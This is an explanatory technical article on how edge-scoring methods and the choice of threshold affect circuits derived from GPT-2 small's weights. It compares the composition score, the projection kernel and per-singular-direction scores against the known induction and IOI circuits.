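# How the edge-score threshold shapes circuits derived from transformer weights

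## Circuits derived from a transformer's weights

A transformer language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside the model produce those probabilities. Researchers often treat the model as a graph, where the nodes are its components and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another's input. A circuit is a small part of this graph that does some recognisable job.

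Researchers usually find a circuit by running the model on chosen text and intervening in its computation. They can also derive one from the weights alone, which in principle takes less compute. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and they determine which components can influence which others, so one can compute a strength for every possible connection without running the model. Someone must then choose how large that strength must be for a connection to count, and the resulting circuit depends on this threshold.

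Most of the evidence on the choice of threshold comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and about 124 million parameters. It is tiny next to current models, but researchers have already traced circuits in it that serve as useful benchmarks.

### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the token plus a vector for the position. Each layer then adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Components only ever add, so the vector that reaches any layer is a plain sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of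 a Transformer*, writes it as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added at position $i$, and the sum runs over all the components that come earlier.

A component reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, and multiplication distributes over a sum. A head in layer 9 therefore receives its own matrix times whatever a head in layer 3 added, regardless of how many other additions came in between. The product of the earlier head's output matrix and the later head's input matrix is a direct connection between the two, though it appears nowhere in the model's code. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They can be close to zero, because a head handles only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions and can write in directions that another head barely reads.

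Layer normalisation complicates the derivation because it rescales the stream before each read. Wang folds nearly all of it into the reading matrices, leaving a single factor that depends on the input and multiplies every coordinate equally. This factor cannot change the ranking of the edges into a given reader, but it changes the strength of each step on a particular text.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

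An attention head carries information from one token position to another. It has four matrices (query, key, value and output), and they do their work in two pairs:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$$

In GPT-2 small each product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64.

The QK matrix fixes where the head looks. For a current position $i$ and a position $j$ no later than it, the head computes $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, divides by a constant, and turns the results for all $j$ into weights that sum to one. The OV matrix fixes what the head moves. The head multiplies the stream vector at each attended position by $W_{OV}$ and adds the weighted total to the stream at the current position. The choice of source is separable from the content that moves, and this is why one can study the two matrices apart. (Many papers call them the "QK circuit" and "OV circuit". That is a different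 sense of the word from the one above, and it does cause confusion.)

### Three channels between two heads

Now take an earlier head, the writer $w$, and a later head, the reader $r$. Split the stream at each position into the writer's contribution, $a = W_{OV,w}u$, and everything else, $b$. Here $u$ is the attention-weighted average of what the writer took in. Put this into the reader's attention computation, with $M$ short for its matrix $W_{QK,r}$, and it expands exactly into four terms:

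$$(b_i + a_i)^\top M\,(b_j + a_j) = b_i^\top M b_j + b_i^\top M a_j + a_i^\top M b_j + a_i^\top M a_j$$

The first term does not involve the writer. In the second, the writer's output enters through the reader's keys, governed by the matrix $W_{QK,r}W_{OV,w}$. In the third, it enters through the reader's queries, governed by $W_{QK,r}^\top W_{OV,w}$. In the fourth, it enters through both. Wang proves that the fourth term, suitably normalised, can never exceed the second or the third, and in GPT-2 small it is at most 0.35 times the smaller of the two, so it has no separate channel.

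In the remaining channel, the values, the writer's output becomes part of what the reader moves, through the product $W_{OV,r}W_{OV,w}$. Queries and keys change where the reader attends, while the value channel makes the two heads behave like a single head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. An edge score measures how strongly the writer's output directions line up with the reader's input directions in one of the three channels. The standard edge score, the composition score, is a normalised size of the matrix product.

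Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, picked a known example of each channel (value, query and key) in GPT-2 small. Heads are written as layer.head, with both numbers counted from zero. Head 3.0 feeds the values of head 7.9, and head 7.9 feeds the queries of head 9.9. For keys, they used the link from previous-token heads to induction heads.

### Three ways to arrive at a circuit

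Most of this literature relies on the definition in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). (This is Kevin Wang; Richard Zhe Wang created the communication map.) *Interpretability in the Wild* treats the model as a computational graph and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Its nodes are whole heads, whereas in some earlier work the nodes were features, meaning directions in the model's internal space.

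Activation patching finds such a subgraph by intervention. The researcher picks a task, a set of prompts and a measure of success, then overwrites one component's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the output changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works back through the graph. It removes each incoming edge in turn and leaves it out if the model's predictions shift by less than a threshold $\tau$. One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm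 visited the edges. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to do the pruning, so that one policy can serve many behaviours without a new search for each.

A second family of methods learns a mask. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) uses DiscoGP, which attaches a trainable on/off switch to every weight and every edge. Gradient descent sets the switches so that the remaining part reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, the discarded part does badly at it, and few switches stay on. On a task of telling voiced from unvoiced consonants, the circuit in the speech encoder HuBERT kept 1.7% of the weights and 0.8% of the edges and scored 96.9% on test data. The same procedure applied to an encoder with random weights scored 86.5%. These figures are for speech encoders and do not carry over to GPT-2, but some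 of what a learned mask finds evidently comes from the search itself.

A weight-derived circuit is a subgraph whose edges are scored from the parameters alone, with no prompts, task or measure of success. It differs from the "weight circuit" in papers on masks, which is the set of parameters that survive masking. The advantage of scoring edges from the weights is that one computation covers the whole model, so nobody has to guess in advance which behaviours are worth studying. The obvious objection is that high alignment between two heads means only that the later one would pick up what the earlier one writes, not that the earlier one writes anything of consequence on real text. Wang concedes this about his own map, which he says "charts potential connectivity, not traffic". By the strict definition, a weight-derived circuit is only a candidate until somebody has tested whether it accounts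 for a behaviour.

### Two known circuits

Checking a weight-derived circuit requires some circuit that researchers already trust. Two do most of this duty.

The first is induction, the copying of a pattern from earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with this circuit raises the probability of "sat". The circuit needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" holds information about "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches the key computed from that information, so the head attends to "sat" and its OV matrix raises the score of "sat" as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to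 the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. Wang counts five induction heads in GPT-2 small and identifies head 4.11 as a previous-token head.

Induction is a favourable case for working from weights, because researchers discovered it partly that way. Elhage and colleagues computed composition scores between the heads of a two-layer model without MLPs and saw strong key composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer ones. They later reported a bug in the code that produced these scores. The corrected scores still showed the main link but added others, including links to two of the induction heads from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Changing the scores therefore changed the list of edges, even in a two-layer model. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*,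 found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices that implement an induction head, again in a small model, with a minimal task and a modified architecture.

The second benchmark is indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small using path patching, a version of activation patching that replaces an attention head's output only along chosen paths. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

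| Head class | What the heads do | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about a token to the next position | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | The same job, by way of the token after the first "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
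| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | At the last token, pass on which name to avoid | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Attend to the remaining name and copy it | The model's output |
| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | Attend to the name and push its score down | The model's output |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name when the name movers are disabled | The model's output |

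The "S" stands for subject. IOI is useful here because a single circuit uses all three channels. It also remains a standard benchmark. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

The IOI circuit is in some respects a poor benchmark for circuits derived from weights. It shares induction and previous-token heads with the induction circuit, so a method that recovers induction also recovers part of IOI, and the two tests are less independent than they look. Wang and colleagues' circuit also consists of heads at particular token positions, and its 26 heads amount to 1.1% of all such head-position pairs. Weights have no token positions, and in a graph of whole heads the same 26 make up 18% of the model. Wang and colleagues did not confirm the induction step in the parameters, which they say was for lack of time, and their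 circuit fails the hardest of their own tests. A weight-derived circuit that disagrees with theirs is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### 28,512 candidate edges

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads. Heads in the same layer read the same state of the residual stream, so they can't feed each other, and every edge must run from an earlier layer to a later one. There are 66 such pairs of layers, each with 144 pairs of heads, which makes 9,504 writer-reader pairs. Each pair has three channels, giving 28,512 candidate edges between heads. Wang puts the total at about 630 million if every MLP neuron also counts as a node.

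A score of zero would rule out an edge without judgement, but scores are essentially never exactly zero. Wang shows that the composition score is zero only when every direction the reader takes in is perpendicular to every direction the writer puts out. Two 64-dimensional subspaces can be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, but there is no reason for trained weights to make them exactly so. Without a cutoff, the graph therefore contains all 28,512 possible edges. Each head in layer 0 connects to all 132 heads above it, and the graph shows only the order of the layers.

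The rule Wang adopts keeps 1,051 edges, or 3.7%. Another standard, which he computes from the same weights but rejects for this purpose, would have kept nearly half. ACDC's $\tau$ is also a choice, but it sets how much change in the model's predictions to ignore. A cutoff on alignment between matrices isn't measured in those terms. As the cutoff rises, edges disappear, then heads lose their last edge and drop out, and eventually the graph may split into disconnected pieces. The open questions are what exactly changes as the cutoff rises, and whether there is any value at which the surviving graph reflects the model more than it reflects the cutoff.

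## What the edge score measures

Each of the three channels comes with its own matrix product, and the composition score is the size of that product relative to the sizes of the two matrices in it. Write $W = W_{OV,w}$ for the writer's matrix and $R$ for the matrix through which the reader takes in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues define the score as

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}, \qquad R = \begin{cases} W_{QK,r}^\top & \text{queries} \\ W_{QK,r} & \text{keys} \\ W_{OV,r} & \text{values} \end{cases}$$

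Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Doubling every entry of $R$ or $W$ doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so the overall scale of a head has no effect on the score.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the root-mean-square length of its output when its inputs are random vectors with unit variance in each coordinate and no favoured direction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), the main critique of the composition score, presents the norm this way. So $C$ describes how much of the writer's output gets through the reader's matrix when the writer's input is random in this sense. Real residual-stream vectors are concentrated in some directions and nearly absent from others. No score computed from these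 two matrices alone can take this into account.

The order of the factors matters too. The bug that Elhage and colleagues found in their code came from moving a factor from one end of the product to the other, which doesn't change a trace or eigenvalues but does change a Frobenius norm. For keys, the faulty code measured how much the reader builds its queries from the same subspace that the writer had moved information into. An induction head needs this overlap with a previous-token head, so the faulty score singled out induction. It was arguably more useful than the correct score for that one purpose.

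### A weighted average of squared cosines

The singular value decomposition breaks the score into parts that one can inspect. It describes a head's matrix by up to 64 perpendicular input directions, 64 perpendicular output directions and 64 singular values. The matrix takes the component of a vector along each input direction, multiplies it by the matching singular value, and sends the result out along the matching output direction. For the reader and the writer,

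$$R = \sum_k \rho_k\, a_k v_k^\top \qquad W = \sum_\ell \omega_\ell\, u_\ell b_\ell^\top$$

where the $v_k$ are the reader's input directions, the $u_\ell$ are the writer's output directions, and $\rho_k$ and $\omega_\ell$ are the singular values. Multiply the two:

$$RW = \sum_{k,\ell} \rho_k\,\omega_\ell\,(v_k^\top u_\ell)\; a_k b_\ell^\top$$

The $a_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $b_\ell$, so the squared norm of this sum is just the sum of its squared coefficients. The term $v_k^\top u_\ell$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_{k\ell}$ between the two directions. The squared norms of $R$ and $W$ are the sums of their squared singular values. Dividing gives the identity that Wang states for writers and readers of any shape:

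$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\rho_k^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}, \quad q_\ell = \frac{\omega_\ell^2}{\sum_j \omega_j^2}$$

The shares $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ each sum to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of 4,096 squared cosines for a pair of heads. In Wang's radio analogy, the cosine measures whether sender and receiver are on the same frequency, $q_\ell$ is the sender's power on that frequency, and $p_k$ is the receiver's amplification.

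Squaring the cosines removes their sign, so a reader that attends towards what the writer wrote can have the same score as one that attends away from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore needed a separate check on their induction heads. They found that the matrix for the key channel had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if the head works by matching tokens.

The averaging also limits how high the score can go, and the limit differs from pair to pair. Suppose two heads use the same 64-dimensional subspace and spread their strength evenly over it. Every share is 1/64 and the squared cosines sum to 64, so $C^2$ is 1/64 and $C$ is only 0.125, even though the subspaces overlap perfectly. Only a pair whose strength sits in a single shared direction can reach 1. A neuron has one input direction and one output direction, so for two neurons $C$ is the absolute cosine between their directions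 and can take any value up to 1. Neurons and heads therefore share a range, which Wang treats as a common scale, but they differ in the maximum they can attain, so a single cutoff on raw $C$ would favour components with concentrated weights. Wang avoids this by standardising each score against its own chance distribution.

### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues treat each head's output matrix and each of its three input matrices as a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The score they propose measures how much two of these subspaces overlap and does not depend on strength.

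The measure rests on principal angles. Take one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible, and call that angle $\phi_1$. Then do the same again, using only vectors perpendicular to the ones already taken, and continue until there are 64 angles. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\phi_i = \|V_r^\top U_w\|_F^2 = \sum_{k,\ell}\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

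In the middle expression, the columns of $V_r$ and $U_w$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reader's input subspace and the writer's output subspace. Any such vectors give the same value, including the singular directions $v_k$ and $u_\ell$, so both scores can be computed from the same 4,096 squared cosines. The projection kernel adds them up, while the composition score first weights them by strength. If all directions within each matrix were equally strong, $C^2$ would be the projection kernel divided by $64^2$, and the two scores would rank all pairs identically.

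The kernel ranges from 0 to 64 and is a soft count of the dimensions that two subspaces share. Two subspaces that share exactly ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10.

The composition score and the projection kernel also differ in which weights they use. For the query channel, the projection kernel uses only the reader's query weights and the writer's output weights. The composition score uses the reader's full QK matrix and the writer's full OV matrix, so it also depends on the reader's key weights and the writer's value weights.

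### Two heads in one plane

A small example separates the scores. Let a writer and a reader both work in the same two-dimensional plane, and let each have one strong direction with a share of 0.9 and one weak direction with a share of 0.1. If the writer's strong direction coincides with the reader's strong direction, and weak with weak, then

$$C^2 = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Now turn the writer by 90 degrees within the plane, so that its strong direction meets the reader's weak one:

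$$C^2 = 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

The plane has not changed, so the projection kernel is 2 in both cases.

Nick Turner and Jack Strand have suggested a modified composition score with a tighter denominator. The product $\|R\|_F\|W\|_F$ is an upper bound on the numerator that most pairs of heads could never reach, however one rotated them. A closer bound comes from sorting both lists of singular values from largest to smallest and pairing them off:

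$$\|RW\|_F^2 \le \sum_k \rho_k^2\,\omega_k^2$$

Using this bound as the denominator is the same as dividing $C^2$ by $\sum_k p_k q_k$, with the shares in the same order. In the example, that sum is 0.82.

| Position of the writer in the plane | $C^2$ | $C^2$ with the tighter denominator | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction on strong | 0.82 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 |
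| Strong direction on weak | 0.18 | 0.22 | 2 |

The tighter denominator corrects the ceiling problem, so the two evenly spread heads with identical subspaces now score 1 instead of 0.125. The corrected composition score still depends on strength, so it is not a measure of overlap. Because the denominator differs from pair to pair, it also changes the ranking. Computing it requires the singular values, which takes little computation for matrices of rank 64.

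Which column is right depends on what an edge should mean. In the bottom row, the writer sends 90% of its squared strength in a direction that the reader hardly amplifies, so a low score seems fair. Wang criticizes the projection kernel for discarding singular values, which makes a direction that a head has almost switched off count as much as the one it uses most. But a singular value measures only gain. The signal that a direction carries also depends on how much the stream contains in that direction, so a weak direction with a large input can matter more than a strong one with no input.

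### The case against the composition score

Yamagiwa and colleagues give several reasons to prefer the kernel, and they are not equally good.

Their main objection is that large singular values dominate the score. A pair can score highly because one or two strong directions align, even if the rest of the two subspaces are poorly aligned. This follows directly from the identity for $C^2$, and nobody disputes it, but the table does not show whether it is a defect.

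They also object that the score depends on parameterization, which is true, but the projection kernel has the same problem. For any invertible matrix $A$, $RW = (RA)(A^{-1}W)$, so inserting $A$ and its inverse doesn't change what passes from writer to reader. It does change $C$, because $\|RA\|_F\|A^{-1}W\|_F$ generally differs from $\|R\|_F\|W\|_F$. It also changes the kernel, because $A$ transforms the reader's and writer's subspaces differently and so generally alters the angles between them. With one-dimensional subspaces the kernel is exactly $C^2$, so the two scores must change together. Rotating the whole residual stream or relabelling a head's own 64 internal coordinates leaves both scores unchanged, but a general change of basis can alter either one, so this argument gives no reason to choose the kernel.

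The evidence on norms is weaker still. In GPT-2 small, the norm of the QK matrices is large in layer 0 and falls with depth, while the norm of the OV matrices gradually rises. In the value channel, pairs with larger denominators tend to have lower composition scores, with a rank correlation of −0.386. Yamagiwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is sensitive to the size of the norms. But multiplying a head's matrix by a constant leaves $C$ unchanged, so a large norm cannot lower the score by itself. Heads with large OV norms must also differ in where their directions point or in how they spread their strength, and depth may well be the reason. The correlation could therefore reflect a fact about the model as easily as a fault in the score.

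Yamagiwa and colleagues also report that standard weight preprocessing, which simplifies the weights without changing the model's output, changes composition scores substantially.

### Agreement in the bulk, disagreement at the top

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters in GPT-2 small. In each channel, they computed both scores for all 9,504 writer-reader pairs and compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

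| Channel | All pairs | Pairs in the top 3% of either score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| Keys | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| Values | 0.866 | 0.186 |

The two scores look nearly interchangeable over all pairs, but they do not agree among the pairs that either score ranks in its top 3%. Many of the pairs that only the composition score ranks in its top 3% have small projection kernels, as one would expect if a few strong directions produced their high composition scores.

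Some of this drop would happen with any two scores that agree imperfectly. Selecting pairs that are high on *either* score includes those where only one score is high, and excludes the long range of low values on which the scores agreed. If two scores followed a joint normal distribution with an overall correlation of 0.87, the same selection would leave a correlation of roughly 0.2. The correlation for values is consistent with this. The negative correlations for queries and keys are lower than selection alone would suggest, although the comparison is rough because the real scores may not be normally distributed.

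Whatever its cause, the disagreement between the two scores matters when choosing a cutoff because it occurs near the top of the ranking, where cutoffs fall. The top 3% of a channel is about 285 pairs, and the rule that Wang adopts keeps 3.7% of the candidate edges. The scores agree in the middle of the ranking, but circuits aren't drawn from there. Two scores with a correlation of 0.87 over all pairs can therefore still produce quite different circuits, and fixing the cutoff but not the score leaves much of the circuit's membership undecided.

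### Which score finds the IOI heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues first compared the projection kernel with the composition score by repeating the old induction experiment on a two-layer attention-only model. For the key channel, the projection kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, each linking one of the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs, and it was also fairly high for many other pairs.

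The researchers tested the score on GPT-2 small using the IOI heads. They started from the labels in *Interpretability in the Wild*, recomputed which heads behave as previous-token or induction heads, and added the unlabelled heads that ranked in the top ten for either behaviour. They also replaced one duplicate-token head with another that scored higher in their replication. This left 36 labelled heads out of 144. They then ranked all pairs of heads by score and, going down the list, tracked precision (the fraction of heads found so far that have a label) and recall (the fraction of labelled heads found so far). The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be near 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have labels.

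They ran the same test on two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using IOI head classes from earlier work by Ruochen Zhang and colleagues. The last column below gives the best result from three other measures. One is a simplified composition score that uses only the two weight matrices that meet in the channel, such as the writer's output weights and the reader's query weights. The other two, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, are general measures of how similar two matrices are.

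| Model | Channel | Projection kernel | Composition score | Best other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 | 0.337 (linear CKA) |
| | Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 | 0.359 (simplified) |
| | Values | 0.289 | 0.215 | 0.428 (Procrustes) |
| | Average | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.356 (linear CKA) |
| BLOOM-560M | Queries | 0.358 | 0.151 | 0.266 (simplified) |
| | Keys | 0.283 | 0.157 | 0.261 (simplified) |
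| | Values | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.193 (linear CKA) |
| | Average | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.224 (simplified) |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Queries | 0.247 | 0.140 | 0.152 (simplified) |
| | Keys | 0.369 | 0.275 | 0.379 (simplified) |
| | Values | 0.137 | 0.156 | 0.135 (simplified) |
| | Average | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.222 (simplified) |

The projection kernel has the best average in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the composition score averages 0.265, barely above what a random ranking should give, and it falls below that level in two of the three channels. But the kernel's advantage comes from the query and key channels. In the value channel, some other measure beats the kernel in every model, and in Qwen2 that measure is the composition score.

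The simplified score helps explain the kernel's advantage. Like the kernel, it leaves out the reader's and writer's other weight matrices, but it still weights directions by strength. Going from the full composition score to the simplified one closes a little under a third of the average gap to the kernel in GPT-2 small, about half in Qwen2 and about two-thirds in BLOOM. So a good part of the improvement comes from leaving out those other matrices, such as the key weights when scoring queries, rather than from ignoring strength.

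Another test compared weights of the same kind, such as queries with queries, to see whether heads in the same class have similar subspaces. The projection kernel did better here too, with an average area of 0.047 against 0.013 in GPT-2 small. Both numbers are low because very few pairs count as correct, such as only 15 pairs of induction heads. The result is evidence that subspaces reflect a head's role, but the test included no writer-reader edges.

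The main test has a similar weakness. It rewards ranking labelled *heads* highly, whatever they connect to, so a pair of IOI heads counts as a success even if the two never exchange anything on IOI prompts. The result therefore supports using the kernel to find which heads belong in a circuit more directly than using it to find the edges.

### What the comparison leaves out

Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that IOI is a limited ground truth, because it is only one task and the composition score may pick up real relationships that the labels don't cover. They suggest repeating the comparison on other tasks with known circuits, such as greater-than and completing a function's documentation. Each head also gets only one label, although many have several roles. Head 10.7, for example, is labeled a negative name mover but also behaves strongly like an induction head. Even some of the links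 that *Interpretability in the Wild* reported have kernels too small to make the top 30 in their channel.

The comparison also ignores MLPs and, for the edge scores, layer normalisation. Two heads that communicate only through an MLP between them therefore look unconnected under either score. Layer normalisation includes a learned scale for each coordinate of the stream. Folding these scales into the reader's matrix stretches some coordinates more than others, which changes both scores, as the matrix $A$ did above.

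All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the method assumes that every head has its own query, key, value and output weights. Many recent models, including Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, instead use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. The projection kernel for keys depends on the reader only through its key weights, and the kernel for values only through its value weights, so every head in a group gets the same key score and the same value score from a given writer. Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2 out of part of their analysis because of these ties. The composition score mostly avoids them, since it also involves the reader's own query or output weights. In a model with grouped-query attention, a cutoff on the kernel's key or value scores keeps or drops all of a group's edges from a given writer together.

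## Scoring parts of heads and learned features instead of whole heads

The composition score and the projection kernel both reduce a pair of heads to one number. In GPT-2 small, the composition score often fails to pick out pairs known to interact. Merullo and colleagues tested links that earlier work had established by intervention, such as the one from S-inhibition head 7.9 to name mover 9.9, and found that these pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head. They cite *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) for the same problem in larger models. But the experiments in that paper use two-layer attention-only models on a synthetic task, so the evidence about GPT-2 comes mostly from Merullo and colleagues. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that the composition score ranked the labelled IOI heads barely better than chance.

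Singh and colleagues suggest one reason a known pair might not stand out. When several heads do the same job, no single link has to be strong. In their model, any one of the three previous-token heads was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy.

The whole-head score sometimes works, though. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, previous-token head 4.11 has the highest score among the heads that write into the keys of each induction head. An explanation of the noise has to be consistent with this result.

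### The whole-head score is an average over 64 parts

Merullo and colleagues' remedy is to score pieces of a head separately. Each term in the writer's singular value decomposition is a rank-one matrix, with one input direction and one output direction. Merullo and colleagues take one term at a time, call it $W_\ell$, and compute its composition score with the later head's full matrix:

$$C_\ell = \frac{\|R\,W_\ell\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W_\ell\|_F}, \qquad W_\ell = \omega_\ell\, u_\ell b_\ell^\top$$

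They number the parts from zero, strongest first, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of head 8.6. The singular value $\omega_\ell$ appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels, which leaves

$$C_\ell^2 = \sum_k p_k \cos^2\theta_{k\ell} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C_\ell^2$$

The squared whole-head score is the average of the squared part scores, weighted by each part's share of the head's strength. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong parts, of which 63 score 0.05 with some reader and one scores 0.30. The whole head scores 0.062. A head whose 64 parts all score 0.062 gets the same score, although none of its parts is especially connected to the reader.

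Because the singular value cancels, a part can score highly even if the head writes almost nothing along its direction. Wang found the same fault in the projection kernel. The parts are also somewhat arbitrary. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the weights can rotate the two directions within their shared plane, which changes their scores. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a different decomposition, with rank-one parts that have few incoming and outgoing edges.

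### Narrow links and wide links

Merullo and colleagues tried this on an example of each channel in GPT-2 small.

| Writer | Reader | Channel | Parts of the writer that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition head 8.6 | Name mover 9.9 | Queries | 8.6.2, about 5 standard deviations above the average part of 8.6 |
| The other S-inhibition heads | Name mover 9.9 | Queries | One or two parts in each head |
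| Duplicate-token head 3.0 | S-inhibition heads | Values | 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | Induction head 5.5 | Keys | None |

Two further checks suggest that these outliers are meaningful. On long sequences of random tokens, the directions of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well. Deleting the top part of an S-inhibition head also usually weakens the suppression of the repeated name.

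Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family, gives partial support. Using path patching, Merullo and colleagues found an inhibition head, 6.6, that feeds a mover head, 9.5. In behavioural measurements, part 6.6.2 of the inhibition head dominates the inhibition signal. The evidence from the weights themselves, however, is a high value-channel score between 6.6.2 and one of Pythia's induction heads. Merullo and colleagues could not compute query or key scores in models like Pythia because these models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so no single fixed QK matrix describes a head.

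The key channel probably lacks an outlier because a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, and that would hardly fit in one or two directions. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues found that the S-inhibition signal is positional. It means "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name", which fits on a line. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, used several kinds of match at once. On a prompt that repeats "Aunt Mary Sue", the relevant heads matched on "Mary" and, independently, on the name belonging to an aunt or uncle.

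If this is right, it also explains Wang's result for head 4.11. A wide link involves many parts of a head, so it is still visible when their scores are averaged into a whole-head score, while a narrow link is visible only in the scores of individual parts. Neither unit is better for every link, and a single cutoff on either score will favour one kind.

### Recovering the IOI circuit from one known part

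Merullo and colleagues also tried to recover the IOI circuit from the weights. They took part 7.9.6 of head 7.9, an S-inhibition head, and looked for earlier heads that write into it and later heads that read from it. The scores were noisy when they used the whole head, but heads from the IOI circuit stood out more clearly when they used 7.9.6 alone.

How much of the circuit this recovers is hard to say. Their main text claims "almost the full IOI circuit", while the appendix with the results claims "a large chunk". They judged the plots by eye and report no cutoff and no count of hits and misses. (An elbow rule, which cuts a sorted list of scores where it bends, would at least replace the eye with a procedure.)

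Merullo and colleagues say that their search used no knowledge of the circuit's function, but they began from a head that earlier researchers had labelled as part of the circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 64 parts each, so somebody who didn't know which heads were in the circuit would have 9,216 possible starting points. They showed that a known part can lead to its neighbours, which is useful but some way short of finding a circuit without prior knowledge of it.

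A second search is closer to what a weight-only method would have to do. Merullo and colleagues took the best-scoring part of every head before layer 9 and ranked these parts by their score with the queries of 9.9. The highest-scoring part was 8.3.0, which is not in the IOI circuit. Heads 6.1, 6.2 and 6.7 also had high-scoring parts, although no earlier work had connected these heads with copying.

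Head 8.3 may well have a real function, since it attends to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am eating", it gives about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that suits the verb and about 5% to one that doesn't. But its effect on 9.9 looks weak. Adding a large multiple of the 8.3.0 output direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's average attention from 9% to 12% on the token that 8.3 attends to, and the results varied across examples. Deleting 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01.

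8.3.0 ranks above every known S-inhibition link into 9.9 on this score, so a cutoff high enough to remove it would also remove all of those links. It is a false positive in a search for the IOI circuit, but it could be a discovery for someone mapping the whole model, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

### 608,256 candidates per channel

Splitting every writer into 64 parts raises the number of candidate edges per channel from 9,504 to 608,256. Splitting the readers as well raises it to about 39 million. The score of each edge is then the absolute cosine between two directions.

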